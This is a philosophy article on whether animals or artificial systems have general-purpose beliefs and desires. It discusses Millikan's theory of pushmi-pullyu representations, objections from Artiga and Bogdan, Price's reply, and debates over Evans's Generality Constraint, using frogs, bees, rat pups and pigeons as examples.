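# Do animals or artificial systems have general-purpose beliefs and desires?

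## What it means for beliefs and desires to be general-purpose

A general-purpose belief or desire is an inner state that a creature can use for many ends, including ends it did not have when it acquired the state. Adult humans plainly have such states. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about which other animals have them and whether any machine does. The answer bears on whether a dog or a computer program literally believes something, or whether "believes" is only a handy word for predicting what it will do. Some philosophers hold that things can go well or badly only for something with desires of its own, so for them the answer also bears on whether the dog or program has interests.

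### A frog and a shopper

When a small dark thing moves across a frog's field of view, certain fibres in the optic nerve fire and the frog snaps. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres while moving objects in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres fired for a small object, about three degrees across or less, but not for a long straight edge. These fibres did not respond when the team waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, but fired strongly when the team moved a fly-sized object across the photograph. Philosophers have called them the frog's "fly detector" ever since.

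In the philosophers' version of the case, the firing can only make the frog snap at the spot where the dark thing is. The frog cannot use the same signal to avoid flies or to remember a corner of the pond as a good hunting ground. This goes somewhat beyond the experiment. Lettvin and colleagues held each frog still on a cork platform, so their recordings show what makes the fibres fire but not what else the brain may do with the signal. The frog's behaviour does fit the philosophers' version, since it will leap at any moving thing of the right size and will starve when surrounded by food that does not move. The fly detector is best treated as an idealized example of a special-purpose state, one that can guide only one kind of action or serve only one need, though real frogs may be more complicated.

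Suppose Ines believes that the corner shop closes at six. She can use this belief to buy milk in time, to catch the shopkeeper as he locks up, or, if the rush comes in the last half hour, to go at four and avoid the crowd. If she decided next week to burgle the shop, she could use the same belief to plan the burglary, even though she had no such goal when she read the sign on the door.

### Representation, belief and desire

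The frog's signal and Ines's belief are both representations, which are inner states that stand for something and can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example of such an error, in which someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. If a state stood for whatever caused it, this state would correctly stand for the paper, among other things, and nobody could ever be mistaken about anything.

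Something has to determine what a state is supposed to match, and one popular answer is biological function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, defines the function of a behaviour, roughly, as the good effects it had often enough in the past to help explain why the species still has the machinery for it. The heart's beating has the function of circulating blood but not of making a thumping noise, because the noise never helped anyone survive. A behaviour can have a function it rarely performs. Most blinks, for example, may do nothing to keep grit out of an eye. On this account the frog's signal is in error when a pellet sets it off, because the snap fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. Philosophers still argue over whether the signal stands for food or just for something small, dark and moving, but the contrast with Ines holds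 either way. Some philosophers also think learning can confer functions, which matters for any state that evolution did not fix in advance.

Beliefs and desires are representations with different jobs. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. A belief is like the inventory because it ought to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because its job is to get the world to fit it. Many animals and machines may have states that do only part of either job. The cautious terms for these states are "belief-like" and "desire-like", which don't imply that they are full beliefs or desires.

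Beliefs and desires produce action only in combination. Ines wants milk, believes that the shop closes at six and is a ten-minute walk away, and sees that it is 5:40, so she leaves now. The beliefs alone would not make her leave, and without them she would not know where to go for milk. Practical inference is the process of combining a belief-like state with a desire-like state to select an action.

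The frog in the philosophers' version needs none of this, and neither does a thermostat. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett points out that a single mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, explains everything we might explain by saying that the thermostat wants the room at 68 degrees and acts on its beliefs about the temperature. No single switch could explain what Ines does, because her trip for milk, her chat with the shopkeeper and her burglary share a belief but have no movement or trigger in common.

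### Three properties under one name

"General-purpose" runs together three properties that a creature could have separately.

One feature of general-purpose beliefs and desires is that the states that register facts are distinct from the states that set goals. A returning honeybee's dance lacks this separation, because the same figure shows other bees where the nectar is and directs them to go there. Millikan calls a single representation that does both jobs a pushmi-pullyu representation, and she gives the fullest account of how the two jobs could be separated.

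A general-purpose state can also serve many goals. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher, has a related idea, which Spurrett summarises in *The Natural History of Desire*. Sterelny holds that belief-like states developed from simple "detection systems", which link a cue directly to a response, by gaining "response breadth", a wider range of behaviours that the state can prompt. But a state can prompt many behaviours that all serve the same goal. A monkey that spots a leopard may climb, freeze or call, depending on where it is sitting, and all three responses serve the need to avoid being eaten. The monkey's state would be general-purpose in the sense that matters here only if the monkey could also use it for another goal, such as steering a rival towards the leopard.

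The remaining property is that representations are recombinable, meaning they have parts that can be combined in new ways. Someone who can think that the shop shuts at six and that the library opens at nine can also think that the library shuts at six, whether or not it does. Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint sets a very strict standard for how much recombinability a creature needs to count as thinking at all.

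A honeybee's representations could allow some recombination and still serve only one goal. Millikan cites evidence that a bee has a mental map of its surroundings, and that watching a dance leads it to mark the nectar's location on the map. The bee can presumably place the mark in many locations, including ones where it has never found nectar, so the map allows some recombination. But if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, the mark serves one goal and still doesn't separate the fact that nectar is there from the instruction to collect it. Millikan presents this as an assumption and notes a finding that complicates it. Bees ignore a dance that places nectar where they have already learned there is a large body of water. What a bee knows about water therefore apparently affects what it does about nectar, which a simple link from dance to flight would not predict.

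The reverse pattern is easy to imagine. Suppose an animal has a dozen states that register facts, and none of them has parts with their own meaning. One state stands for water in the hollow. The animal can use that state when it wants to drink, bathe, or ambush other animals that come to drink. This animal represents facts separately from goals, and it can use one fact for many goals. But no part of the state stands for the hollow alone, so the animal would need a new state to think that there is a snake in the hollow.

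Real animals may be less uniform than either case. In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that an animal can have "islands of practical rationality". It has genuine reasons for acting within one context, such as its social dealings, but cannot carry them over to another. It lacks what she calls "inferential promiscuity", the freedom to bring any belief to bear on any other. If she is right, the question of whether an animal has general-purpose beliefs will often have no simple yes or no answer.

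### Why generality pays

Suppose a creature has to deal with five facts and has four goals. If it has no way of combining them, it needs a separate link for each relevant pairing of a fact with a goal, specifying what to do when that fact holds and that goal is active. That makes up to 5 × 4 = 20 links, since some facts will have no bearing on some goals. A creature that stores facts and goals separately needs 5 + 4 = 9 states and one procedure for combining them. In general, with m facts and n goals, the first creature needs up to m × n links, while the second needs m + n states and the procedure.

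| Facts | Goals | Dedicated links, at most | Separate states (plus one procedure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 120 |

Adding a fifth goal widens the gap. The linked creature needs up to five more links, each acquired through trial and error or slow natural selection. The other creature adds one state and can immediately use all five facts to pursue the new goal. The gap also widens when actions depend on two facts at once. Five facts form ten pairs, so with four goals the linked creature could need forty more links, while the other creature still needs only nine states.

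The same arithmetic applies to representations of facts if their parts can be recombined. With nine representations, five of places and four of kinds of thing, a creature can represent twenty different facts about what is where.

The top row of the table describes the frog's case, where a dedicated link works better. One fact with one use needs only one link, whereas a separate belief and desire would require two states and a procedure for combining them. That procedure would have to find the facts relevant to the goal, and the fly could be gone before it finished. Sterelny, as Spurrett summarises him, makes a version of this point about the environment. Simple detection works well enough when a creature can directly detect the things that matter to it. When it cannot, selection can favour "decoupled" representations, which are not tied to a particular response.

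None of this shows how any actual creature works. Even the starting point, an animal with only cue-to-response links, may never have existed. Walmsley (2022), who defends Sterelny, reports two objections. Christensen argues that the most complex control system in Sterelny's story evolved as early as the nervous system. Akins and Pollon argue that the simplest one cannot explain much of even the most basic behaviour. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect general-purpose states in creatures that have many needs and live in a changeable world, but experiments are needed to find out whether they have them.

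### Three tests

In familiar situations, a creature with twenty well-practiced links can behave exactly like one with nine states and a procedure. An experimenter can tell them apart only by changing something, and there are three useful things to change.

An experimenter can test whether a belief is general-purpose by changing the goal and keeping the fact the same. Ines already has her milk, but today she wants to return the shopkeeper's umbrella. If her belief about closing time can serve many goals, she will use it at once. If she has only a link between closing time and milk, she will have to learn about umbrellas separately, by walking to a locked door a few times. The test is whether she succeeds without retraining, because enough practice would give her a new link for umbrellas, and the two designs would again look alike. A full stomach can also switch off a link, so a creature that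 merely stops acting when it no longer wants the reward has shown less than one that uses old knowledge for a new goal.

The experimenter can also change the fact and keep the goal. Suppose Ines reads a notice saying that the shop now shuts at five. If one belief feeds all her plans, this one correction should show up in all of them. She goes earlier for the milk and with the umbrella, and she reconsiders when the shop will be quiet. A creature with dedicated links would correct only the link it had practised since the change, and would still turn up at half past five for everything else. The experimenter therefore needs to test uses that the creature has had no chance to practise since the change, because retraining every link would remove the difference in behaviour.

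The most demanding test uses a combination of beliefs and desires that the creature has never met before. Suppose Ines knows that the shop shuts at six, and a neighbour once told her that the shopkeeper keeps the spare key to the village hall. The first time she needs to get into the hall at seven, she goes to the shop before six, though nobody ever taught her those two facts and that goal together. The test must not involve retraining, because a creature can store any combination it has already met as a single piece and replay it without combining anything. One success might be luck or depend on similarity to an older case, but a long run of successes on combinations that the experimenter picked is much harder to explain that way.

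When an animal fails to adjust its behavior to a change, the failure is weaker evidence against general-purpose beliefs and desires than it seems. The animal may not have noticed the change, or it may have acted out of habit. People sometimes drive to their old office the week after a move, and this doesn't show that they have no beliefs about where they work.

Successes carry a different risk, that the combination was not new. An animal may have inherited a link instead of learning it, and a language model has trained on so much text that the text may have included almost any everyday pairing of facts. So "without retraining" has to cover the whole history of the animal or model, including the animal's ancestry, as well as the laboratory trials.

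## Millikan's account of how beliefs and desires could separate

Many designs of mind could lie between the frog's signal and Ines's belief, and Ruth Millikan has tried for decades to describe some of them. She works mostly by reasoning rather than experiment, and in *What's inside a thinking animal?* she grants that philosophers can only suggest what structures scientists might look for, and that the questions are "rock-bottom empirical". Her theory is best read as a list of designs that an animal might have, roughly in the order evolution could have produced them.

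### A maker and a user

In Millikan's theory, a representation is something that one system makes for another to use. The two systems can be two animals or two parts of one animal, so long as natural selection or learning has fitted them to work together. The philosopher Marc Artiga illustrates the theory with beavers in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, a paper that criticises it. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers escape. Escaping when they hear a splash has helped beavers because there was often danger, and when there was none, escaping wasted time and energy. So the splash stands for danger, even if most splashes are false alarms.

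The splash has both descriptive and directive content. Its descriptive content is that danger is near, which is the condition that must hold for the users' response to do its job in the usual way. Its directive content is the users' escape, which is the result the splash has the function of getting them to bring about.

A honeybee's dance works in the same way but has more structure. If a bee rotates the long axis of its dance, the direction it indicates for the nectar changes to match, and so does the direction in which the watching bees fly. One rule therefore covers many dances, including dances that no bee has yet performed. But as Millikan (2008) points out in *Some Different Ways to Think*, no variation on the dance gives the position of anything except nectar, or gives the nectar's position relative to anything except the hive and the sun. An English translation such as "there is nectar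 north of the hive" has separate words for the nectar and the hive, but nothing in the dance corresponds to either word. The dance is also outside the bees, so it isn't a thought. If the maker, the map and the user were all inside one animal, Millikan would count the result as a primitive kind of cognition.

Millikan argues that a pushmi-pullyu representation, which serves as both news and instruction, is simpler than a representation that does only one of these jobs, and is not a belief and an instruction combined. Her example is a hen calling its chicks to food. A chick with separate beliefs and desires would take the call as news that there is food over there, recall that it wants to eat, and conclude that it should go. Millikan assumes that real chicks don't reason this way, and that the call simply brings them to wherever the hen is. If so, nothing in the chick could use the news and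 the instruction separately.

### The rat pup

For the first few days of its life, a rat pup that feels a nipple touch its face will turn and suck, whether or not it is hungry. A few days later it does this only when hungry. In an essay she seems to have written around 1997, Millikan uses this change to show how a perception could separate from an action. She cites no experiment for the change, so the example illustrates a possible step more than it provides evidence that evolution took it.

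In the newborn, one signal registers the nipple and sets off the sucking. The older pup also has a hunger signal, which occurs when the body is short of food and has the function of ending the shortage by making the pup suck. Neither signal is now enough on its own, since a hungry pup with no nipple has nothing to suck, and a full pup that touches a nipple leaves it alone. Millikan supposes that the nipple signal still fires in the full pup, and that hunger controls only whether it gets through to the nerves for sucking. On this account, the full pup still perceives the nipple as something to suck, although it isn't going to suck it. Millikan describes this as perceiving an "affordance", the psychologist James Gibson's term for a possibility for action that an animal perceives around it.

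The pup doesn't yet have a belief about the nipple, because the signal still has only one use, even if that use can now be delayed. Linking many such signals together would not change this. Millikan repeats a story, which she says is largely apocryphal, about snakes that chase a mouse by sight, strike it by its warmth and swallow it by its smell, and can't use any of these senses for the other two jobs. Such a snake would perceive something to chase, then something to strike, then something to swallow, but would never perceive that these were all one mouse. Millikan thinks it would still be natural to say that an animal with long, branching chains of affordances did not think, even though it could behave very flexibly and find its way to food from many starting points.

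Millikan needs two more steps to get from affordances to facts. First, an animal that eats mice and frogs and runs away from snakes would waste resources on a separate pair of eyes for each, so it does better with one visual system for all its needs. The more needs the system serves, the less the states it produces are tied to any particular action. Second, eyes that can pick out mice, frogs, snakes and members of the animal's own species will also take in enough information to pick out almost any small object, including many that the animal has no use for. If the animal can also experiment with this surplus information or search it for patterns, it perceives some facts for no particular purpose. Millikan says that it then has "completely general purpose icons", an icon being her word for a structured state that maps onto something.

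Millikan's account depends heavily on the mechanism for experimenting. On her theory, information that reaches an animal's eyes represents nothing until some user relies on it, and surplus information by definition has no user yet. The mechanism that searches for uses therefore has to be the user. Without it, the animal's good eyesight would produce a lot of unused nerve activity but no extra representations.

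Her account of desires is less detailed. On the standard view that she reports, some drives arise with age or in regular cycles without an external trigger, and these might set a goal without registering any fact. But such a drive affects only the timing of the animal's actions. It has no structure that represents what would count as success, whereas Ines's desire for milk represents the result she wants. Millikan uses mental maps to explain desires like Ines's, because an animal with such a map could mark the place where it wants to be.

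### Putting fact and goal back together

A map can't guide anyone by itself, even with the destination marked. Someone carrying a street map has to recognise a landmark, such as a church, and find it on the map before they can tell which way to walk. Millikan counts this as inference, because two representations that share an element (here the map and the view, which share the church) yield a conclusion that neither would yield alone. She is willing to say that bees make this kind of inference, if they have maps.

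Working out how to bring something about is harder than finding a route through space. Suppose an animal wants to be in a shelter that doesn't exist yet. It would have to imagine chains of events until it found one that led from its present situation to the shelter. A traveller can work out a direct line home because space has a fixed geometry, but possible futures branch without end and there is no direct line through them. Millikan thinks an animal able to search these futures would be very different from the bees.

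Neither a pure belief nor a pure desire can produce action alone, so Millikan concludes that an animal must already be capable of practical inference before it can use either. The older rat pup suggests how this capacity could have evolved first, even though an animal with nothing separate to combine would seem to have no use for it. The pup's nervous system already combines a signal about what is present with a signal about what is needed to determine whether it sucks, although both signals are still tied to sucking. Evolution could have added many more junctions of this kind before any state became a pure belief or a pure desire.

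### Why full belief needs negation

A belief with no practical use also cannot be checked through use. If an animal wrongly treats all beetles as food, it will eventually waste time on an inedible one or get sick. A false belief about the far side of the moon has no such consequences, so experience will not correct it in the same way. Millikan argues that a creature can correct such beliefs only if it can notice when they conflict.

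Suppose a healer put balm on a wound yesterday and infers from past cases that it will be closed today. She then sees that it is open. This will lead her to revise her opinion of the balm only if she grasps that a wound can't be both open and closed. A creature could keep one representation of the wound as closed and another of it as open without recognising that they contradict each other. Bees can't represent a conflict at all. Two dances that place nectar in different places may both be correct, and the absence of a dance for the eastern meadow doesn't represent the meadow as having no nectar.

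Understanding that something open cannot also be closed is already a large step, and negation goes beyond it. To think that the wound is not closed is to think that it is in some state incompatible with being closed, without specifying which.

Millikan ties negation to sentence-like structure, with a subject and a predicate. "This wound is open" conflicts with "this wound is closed" but not with "that wound is closed", so a creature that can detect the conflict must track both which thing each representation is about and what it ascribes to that thing. The philosopher Papineau (2002) explains her view that properties exclude one another in a way that the things that have them do not, so identifying properties takes a richer mental structure that includes negation. Millikan concludes that if animals lack negation, all their concepts would have to be either inherited or tied directly to action,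 because they could not test a new concept in any other way.

Millikan's standard for full belief is much stricter than the standard for a general-purpose state. An animal could use its knowledge of a water hole for many purposes and still be unable to represent that a place has no water. Evidence that a species lacks negation would count against its having beliefs in Millikan's full sense, but would leave open whether it can use one fact for many goals.

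### What a dog knows about its owner

In *What's inside a thinking animal?*, Millikan imagines that you share a house with a person named Bret and a dog named Rover. You and Rover can both recognise Bret from the front or back, near or far, standing or lying down, and by voice through a wall. Rover can also use smell, and you can use Bret's signature. The light and sound that reach you differ greatly each time, but you both treat them as information about one person, so you can add what you learn today to what you learned about Bret last week. Millikan calls this ability a unicept. There are also unicepts of kinds and properties. Like any ability, unicepts sometimes fail.

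Rover and his owner may test their unicepts in different ways. Rover needs to handle cats and rabbits differently, since a cat may climb a tree or turn and scratch, while a rabbit dives into the brush. Learning to deal with both successfully is evidence that he is telling them apart. A practical unicept is one that natural selection or individual learning has tested through success in action.

People can also test a unicept by checking whether judgements they reach by different methods agree. If something looks square from several positions, feels square, and passes checks with a carpenter's square and a measurement of its diagonals, then these methods are probably all picking up the same property. Similarly, if alcohol, mercury and gas thermometers all give the same melting point for what seems to be the same substance, that is evidence that there is one substance and that the thermometers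 measure one quantity. Agreement with other people also helps, although Millikan rejects the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that it is the only adequate test. A theoretical unicept is one that a thinker can test through agreement between judgements before having any practical use for it. This test requires negation, because without it the thinker could not register that two judgements conflict.

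Millikan suspects that only humans have theoretical unicepts. She places the main difference between humans and other animals in how they form concepts, and gives less weight to differences in practical reasoning. People driving a car or hoeing a garden do little reasoning, she says, and mostly follow affordances towards a goal they have reached before, much as other animals do. Humans plan much further ahead, but she regards that as a difference of degree. The difference in kind is that humans can learn about Napoleon after Elba or the height of a mountain and use that knowledge in their plans only later, if ever.

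Her evidence for the animal half of this claim is weak. She quotes a 1991 summary by the psychologist Merlin Donald, who wrote that apes sign only when the prompt and the reward are present or very close. She adds that experimenters always train animals by rewarding them, and that nobody expects an animal to learn a new concept any other way. But experimenters use rewards partly because they need the animal to do something measurable, so their use of rewards doesn't show what animals learn without them.

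Even if she is right, practical unicepts can still support general-purpose states. "Practical" describes how the ability proved useful enough to be kept, and an ability kept because it helped at feeding time may be available for much else. Rover can use what he knows about Bret to get a walk, to find company or to avoid a bath. Millikan allows that animals like Rover may use such knowledge in inferences. It is still an open question whether Rover can put it to a use for which neither he nor his ancestors had any practice, and her distinction doesn't settle that.

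### Whether Millikan changed her mind

*What's inside a thinking animal?* is undated, but it refers to a book on unicepts as forthcoming, and Millikan's curriculum vitae (2019) dates that book to 2017. The paper is therefore one of her later statements.

Negation has had a consistent role in Millikan's account. "Styles of Rationality" (2006) compares practical reasoning to searching for a proof by trial and error. In *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, the philosopher Alison Springle explains that the essay distinguishes two ways of doing this search in one's head. One works on perceived affordances, and some animals may share it. The other requires a thinker to recognise contradictions among facts beyond immediate perception, and only humans appear capable of it. The later paper keeps this boundary and adds that recognising contradictions is useful for testing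 concepts. It gives a new reason for the boundary by locating the main break in concept formation.

Her view of whether other animals represent plain facts has been less consistent. In 1995 Millikan expected beliefs and desires to have evolved later than pushmi-pullyu states, but did not say which animals had them. In the essay from about 1997, she attributed more to animals, allowing for some that represent pure facts and crediting bees with inference. *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) still recognised descriptive, directive and pushmi-pullyu representations, according to Metapsychology's review. In a passage Artiga quotes from the book, she denied that representations of properties used for detecting useful objects are pushmi-pullyu, because they have no practical purpose settled in advance.

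Millikan (2025), in *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, is much more restrictive. She writes that mice seem to perceive and learn only how to do things, never that something is the case, and that animal knowledge "might all be just knowing how". She suggests that humans were the first to collect "dead facts", which have no known use when someone learns them. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier allowance for an animal that perceives facts for indeterminate uses, so she has changed her position, or at least now doubts it. She also now suggests that thought may have had propositional structure before language did, whereas the unicepts paper has that structure developing alongside language.

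Millikan holds the newer view tentatively. Springle objected that animals explore new places and learn things they only might need, and that "dead" facts are useful in human inquiry. Millikan (2025) did not answer either point directly in *Reply to Alison Springle*. She wrote that she would have to rethink whether animals are rational in any sense, and that she was no longer sure of any argument that declarative thought needs language.

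Her main evidence in 2025 comes from the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who spent three years trying to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He first claimed success, but after reviewing his own and other researchers' films, he concluded that apes sign only to get rewards and never to share information. This is good evidence about what chimpanzees communicate but much weaker evidence about what they know. Terrace's explanation, that humans are unusually cooperative and like to share information, would explain why chimpanzees don't state facts even if they know many.

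### Whose labels these are

The paired terms "special-purpose" and "general-purpose" come from the philosopher Carolyn Price's *Functions in Mind* (2001), where "Special-Purpose Systems" and "General-Purpose Systems" are the titles of two parts. They are not Millikan's standard terms. She writes of "general purpose icons" in the essay from about 1997, but neither that essay nor the 1995 paper uses "special-purpose" as the opposite. In 1995 she calls beliefs and desires "dedicated", because beliefs are dedicated to facts and desires to goals, and she calls the earlier structures that do both jobs "multipurpose", so reading "dedicated" as "special-purpose" gets her theory backwards.

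### Artiga's objection

Artiga argues that Millikan's theory, taken at its word, makes pure beliefs and pure desires impossible. His argument has four premises.

1. A state is a representation only if it stands between a maker and a user that have the right functions.
2. In every such case there is some condition that explains how the user has succeeded, and there are some effects that the state has the function of making the user produce.
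3. The state describes that condition.
4. The state directs those effects.

It follows that every representation, simply by being one, both describes and directs. Ines's belief about closing time and her desire for milk would then both be pushmi-pullyu representations. This would conflict with Millikan's view that some human states only describe or only direct. It would also remove what Artiga takes to be the main reason for accepting pushmi-pullyu representations, which is that they could explain where purely descriptive and purely directive representations came from.

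Artiga considers three replies. One is that a representation only has to help its user, and need not make the user do anything in particular. Artiga answers that helping a user just is contributing to what the user does, and that without some definite effects nothing would settle what the representation describes. He is right about this, because Millikan defines descriptive content by the conditions for the user's success, so her account needs something for the user to succeed at.

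Another reply draws on Sterelny's idea of decoupled representations and suggests that a state may direct behaviour only if it is still tied to a response. Artiga asks us to imagine beavers that react to a splash in many ways, some hiding, some attacking, some guarding the burrow and some stopping to think. The splash still stands for a predator, because all these reactions succeeded only when there was one. But this explanation requires a definite set of reactions whose success is being explained, so Artiga concludes that the splash still has the function of producing that set.

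For beliefs, this reply is stronger than Artiga allows. Ines's belief helps her buy milk, return umbrellas and plan burglaries only if the shop closes at six, and this shared condition is enough to fix what the belief describes. But a belief can have a definite set of uses without giving a definite instruction. If the hen moves, the chicks go to its new location. If Ines learns that the shop closes at five, what she does next depends on what she wants, and she may do nothing. So the users of the two representations work differently. The hen's representation settles which result its user should bring about, while Ines's belief settles this only when combined with a desire. This difference also bears on content, since a directive representation is one that shows what is to be done.

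The same test applies to a case that Artiga raises, in which a rat presses a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. Hunger affects whether the rat acts on the light, not which of several goals it uses the light to pursue, so the rat's state is still pushmi-pullyu. The boundary is blurred for states that serve a few goals, and Millikan has not always drawn it in the same place. In 1995 she treated the perceived layout of one's surroundings as pushmi-pullyu even though it supports walking, climbing and grasping, and Artiga fairly cites this against her.

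The last reply restricts directive content to "basic" representations, but it fails as it stands. Artiga points out that the defender would need an objective feature that distinguishes the basic cases and explains why their content differs. Being primitive can't be that feature, because Millikan also finds pushmi-pullyu representations in sophisticated human thought. An intention to leave on Friday directs what you will do and also describes your future, so that you can plan around it. When a parent tells a child that "we don't eat peas with our fingers", the sentence describes a custom and imposes it.

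Artiga's argument is a stronger objection to Millikan's account of desires than to her account of beliefs, because decoupling explains how a state could stop directing, but she has no matching explanation of how a state could stop describing. A craving for salt helped an animal's ancestors when they were short of salt, so on Millikan's theory it describes a shortage as well as directing the animal to salt. It still describes the shortage when the animal has many ways to get salt. Even a drive that comes on in regular cycles must have helped only under some conditions, and by the third premise it describes those conditions.

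That leaves a gap in her account of pure desires, but it doesn't rule out general-purpose desires. A craving for salt that also registers a shortage can still combine with any belief about where to find salt. Artiga leaves open whether to give up pushmi-pullyu representations or revise the general theory. Someone who revised the theory could keep the bee dance's double role, because that role depends on what bees do with the dance.

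### Bogdan's objection and Price's reply

The philosopher Radu Bogdan raised a different problem for every theory that explains content through function. Such theories work well for the frog's signal because it has one use, and the theorist can ask what has to be true for that use to succeed. A general-purpose belief has no fixed use, so the theorist seems to have nothing to start from. If Bogdan is right, these theories can explain the content of other states but not of general-purpose beliefs, which most need explaining.

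Price, in *General-purpose content*, holds that "general-purpose" is best understood as "interest-independent". An interest-independent state represents what it does regardless of whether it serves any interest of the creature that has it. Serving many goals is not enough, because a state that helped with feeding, mating and escape might still get its content from those three interests together.

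This definition rules out an easy answer to Bogdan, which is to derive the content of a judgement from how a person has used it, or its component concepts, in the past. Price rejects this answer because people can form judgements and concepts that never help them satisfy any interest. She looks instead at how people learn to make a judgement, focusing on perceptual judgements whose content is learned. She proposes that a mechanism controls this learning, and that its function is to bring the information the judgement carries into harmony with the way the person uses the judgement in inference.

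Suppose Ines is learning to recognise elms only because she likes knowing the names of trees. She judges that a tree is an elm when she sees a certain outline, and infers that its leaves will be rough and lopsided at the base. One day she judges a tree to be an elm, touches its leaves and finds them smooth. If Price is right, a mechanism in Ines now adjusts either the outline that triggers the judgement or the conclusions she draws from it, until both fit the same kind of tree. Her judgement is then about elms even if it never has a practical use, because the mechanism that adjusts it has a function.

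Millikan already had part of this answer in 1995, when she compared the systems that form beliefs to the mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour. A chameleon on an unusual background may produce a pattern that no chameleon has produced before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding it, because that is what the mechanism is for. Similarly, someone's belief that persimmons cure mumps can have a function even though nobody's ancestors had that belief. The comparison explains new beliefs, but it explains useless ones less easily, since all the chameleon's patterns serve the single purpose of concealment. Price fills this gap with a mechanism that can finish its job before the belief has served any purpose. Millikan's theoretical unicepts, which thinkers test by agreement among judgements, fill it in her own theory.

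Price's reply refutes the claim that function-based theories can never give content to general-purpose beliefs, because a single coherent case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. Only psychological research can establish whether human brains contain such a mechanism. The case she works out is also narrow. Ines learned when the shop closes by reading a sign, not by perceiving it close, and her belief depends on what the words mean and whether the shopkeeper can be trusted. Desires would need a separate account. A desire is not mistaken when it fails to match the world, so a mechanism that harmonises information with inference would have nothing to correct.

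## Arguments about how much recombination is required

Price's account explains how a general-purpose judgement could get its content, but it leaves open how freely a creature must be able to recombine the parts of its judgements before they count as beliefs. Some philosophers have proposed standards, ranging from being able to form every possible combination to being able to form only a few. Others put more weight on what a creature can do with the combinations than on how many it can form.

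### The Generality Constraint

The strictest well-known standard is Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under it, anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have an idea of, and that b is F, for every other thing b they can think about. Evans limited this to combinations that make sense, so nobody has to be able to think that the number seven is asleep.

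Suppose Ines can think about the shop, the library and the village hall, and has the ideas of being open, being crowded, being green and being on fire. Three subjects and four predicates give 12 possible thoughts. Suppose she has had only four of them: that the shop is open, that the library is crowded, that the hall is green and that the shop is on fire. Those four use all seven of her ideas, so the constraint requires her to be able to think the other eight. For example, she must be able to entertain the thought that the library is on fire, which means understanding what would be the case if it were true, but she needn't believe it or have any reason to wonder about it. If she then learns of a bakery, she can immediately think four new thoughts about it.

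Evans thought that meeting the generality constraint was necessary for thinking, not just useful. When we say that Ines thinks the shop is open, we explain her thought by two abilities: the ability to think about the shop and a grasp of what it is for something to be open. If she could only think about the shop as open, nothing would show that she had two abilities instead of one.

This reason supports a weaker conclusion than Evans's. If Ines could think of the shop as open, crowded and green but, because of an odd brain injury, never as on fire, the gap would need explaining, but we would still have good grounds for saying that she could think about the shop. If the constraint is a condition on having beliefs, this one gap means that she has no beliefs about the shop, whereas if it is an ideal, she only falls a little further short of it. Evans's reason fits the ideal better, because two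 abilities can be distinct without combining in every possible way.

### All combinations or some

Several philosophers have therefore defended weaker versions. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for the strong constraint and gives a new argument for a weak one. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions, dismisses some as ill-motivated and argues that invertebrates meet the rest. His weak constraint requires, roughly, that if a creature can think that a is F, it can also think that a has some other property and that some other thing is F.

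The strong and weak constraints diverge quickly as a creature acquires more ideas. If Ines's twelve thoughts form a grid, the weak constraint requires at least two thoughts in every row and column, so eight could be enough. With 100 subjects and 100 predicates, the strong constraint requires 10,000 thoughts, while the weak one could be met with 200. A creature might have learned those 200 thoughts one at a time, so only new combinations would show that it meets the weak constraint.

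Even weak standards exclude some clever behaviour. The female of one Australian digger wasp builds a tower over the hole where she lays her eggs, and stops when it is three of her own body lengths high. For Carruthers, concepts are the building blocks of thought, and he uses the wasp to illustrate how something can resemble a concept without being one. If her measurement can only end this one stage of building, she can't use it to think of anything else as three body lengths high.

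Carruthers also holds that minds consist largely of modules, processing systems that each deal with a particular problem and have little access to information elsewhere in the mind. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that minds built this way cannot satisfy the Generality Constraint, which requires concepts to combine freely whatever they are about. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, likewise denies that honeybees satisfy it. On the modular view, bees seem to use one system to find their way inside the hive and another outside it. If each system keeps its own representations, a bee may be unable to combine representations from the two. That would violate Evans's version of the constraint but not the weak one, so much of this dispute is about which standard to apply, and more facts about bees would not end it.

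### Approximate quantities

The way some representations encode information may limit how far they can recombine. People and many other animals can tell which of two collections is larger without counting. Their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers, so an animal that easily tells 5 from 10 may fail to tell 9 from 10. The philosopher Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that the representations behind this ability violate the Generality Constraint.

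Suppose a pigeon can represent that 10 pecks are more than 5, and that 9 are more than 4. If it could freely recombine its representations of 9, 10 and "more than", it could also represent that 10 are more than 9. Beck thinks it cannot, and concludes that its representations of quantity are not made of concepts, even though it uses them for comparisons that go beyond what it currently perceives.

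One might reply that the pigeon can form the combination but represents the numbers imprecisely. If its representation of ten varies from one occasion to the next and often overlaps with its representation of nine, it will sometimes get the order wrong, though over thousands of trials it might still be right slightly more than half the time. For 99 and 100, even this small advantage might be undetectable. But then it is doubtful that the pigeon has separate representations of 99 and 100, and the constraint only covers ideas that a creature has.

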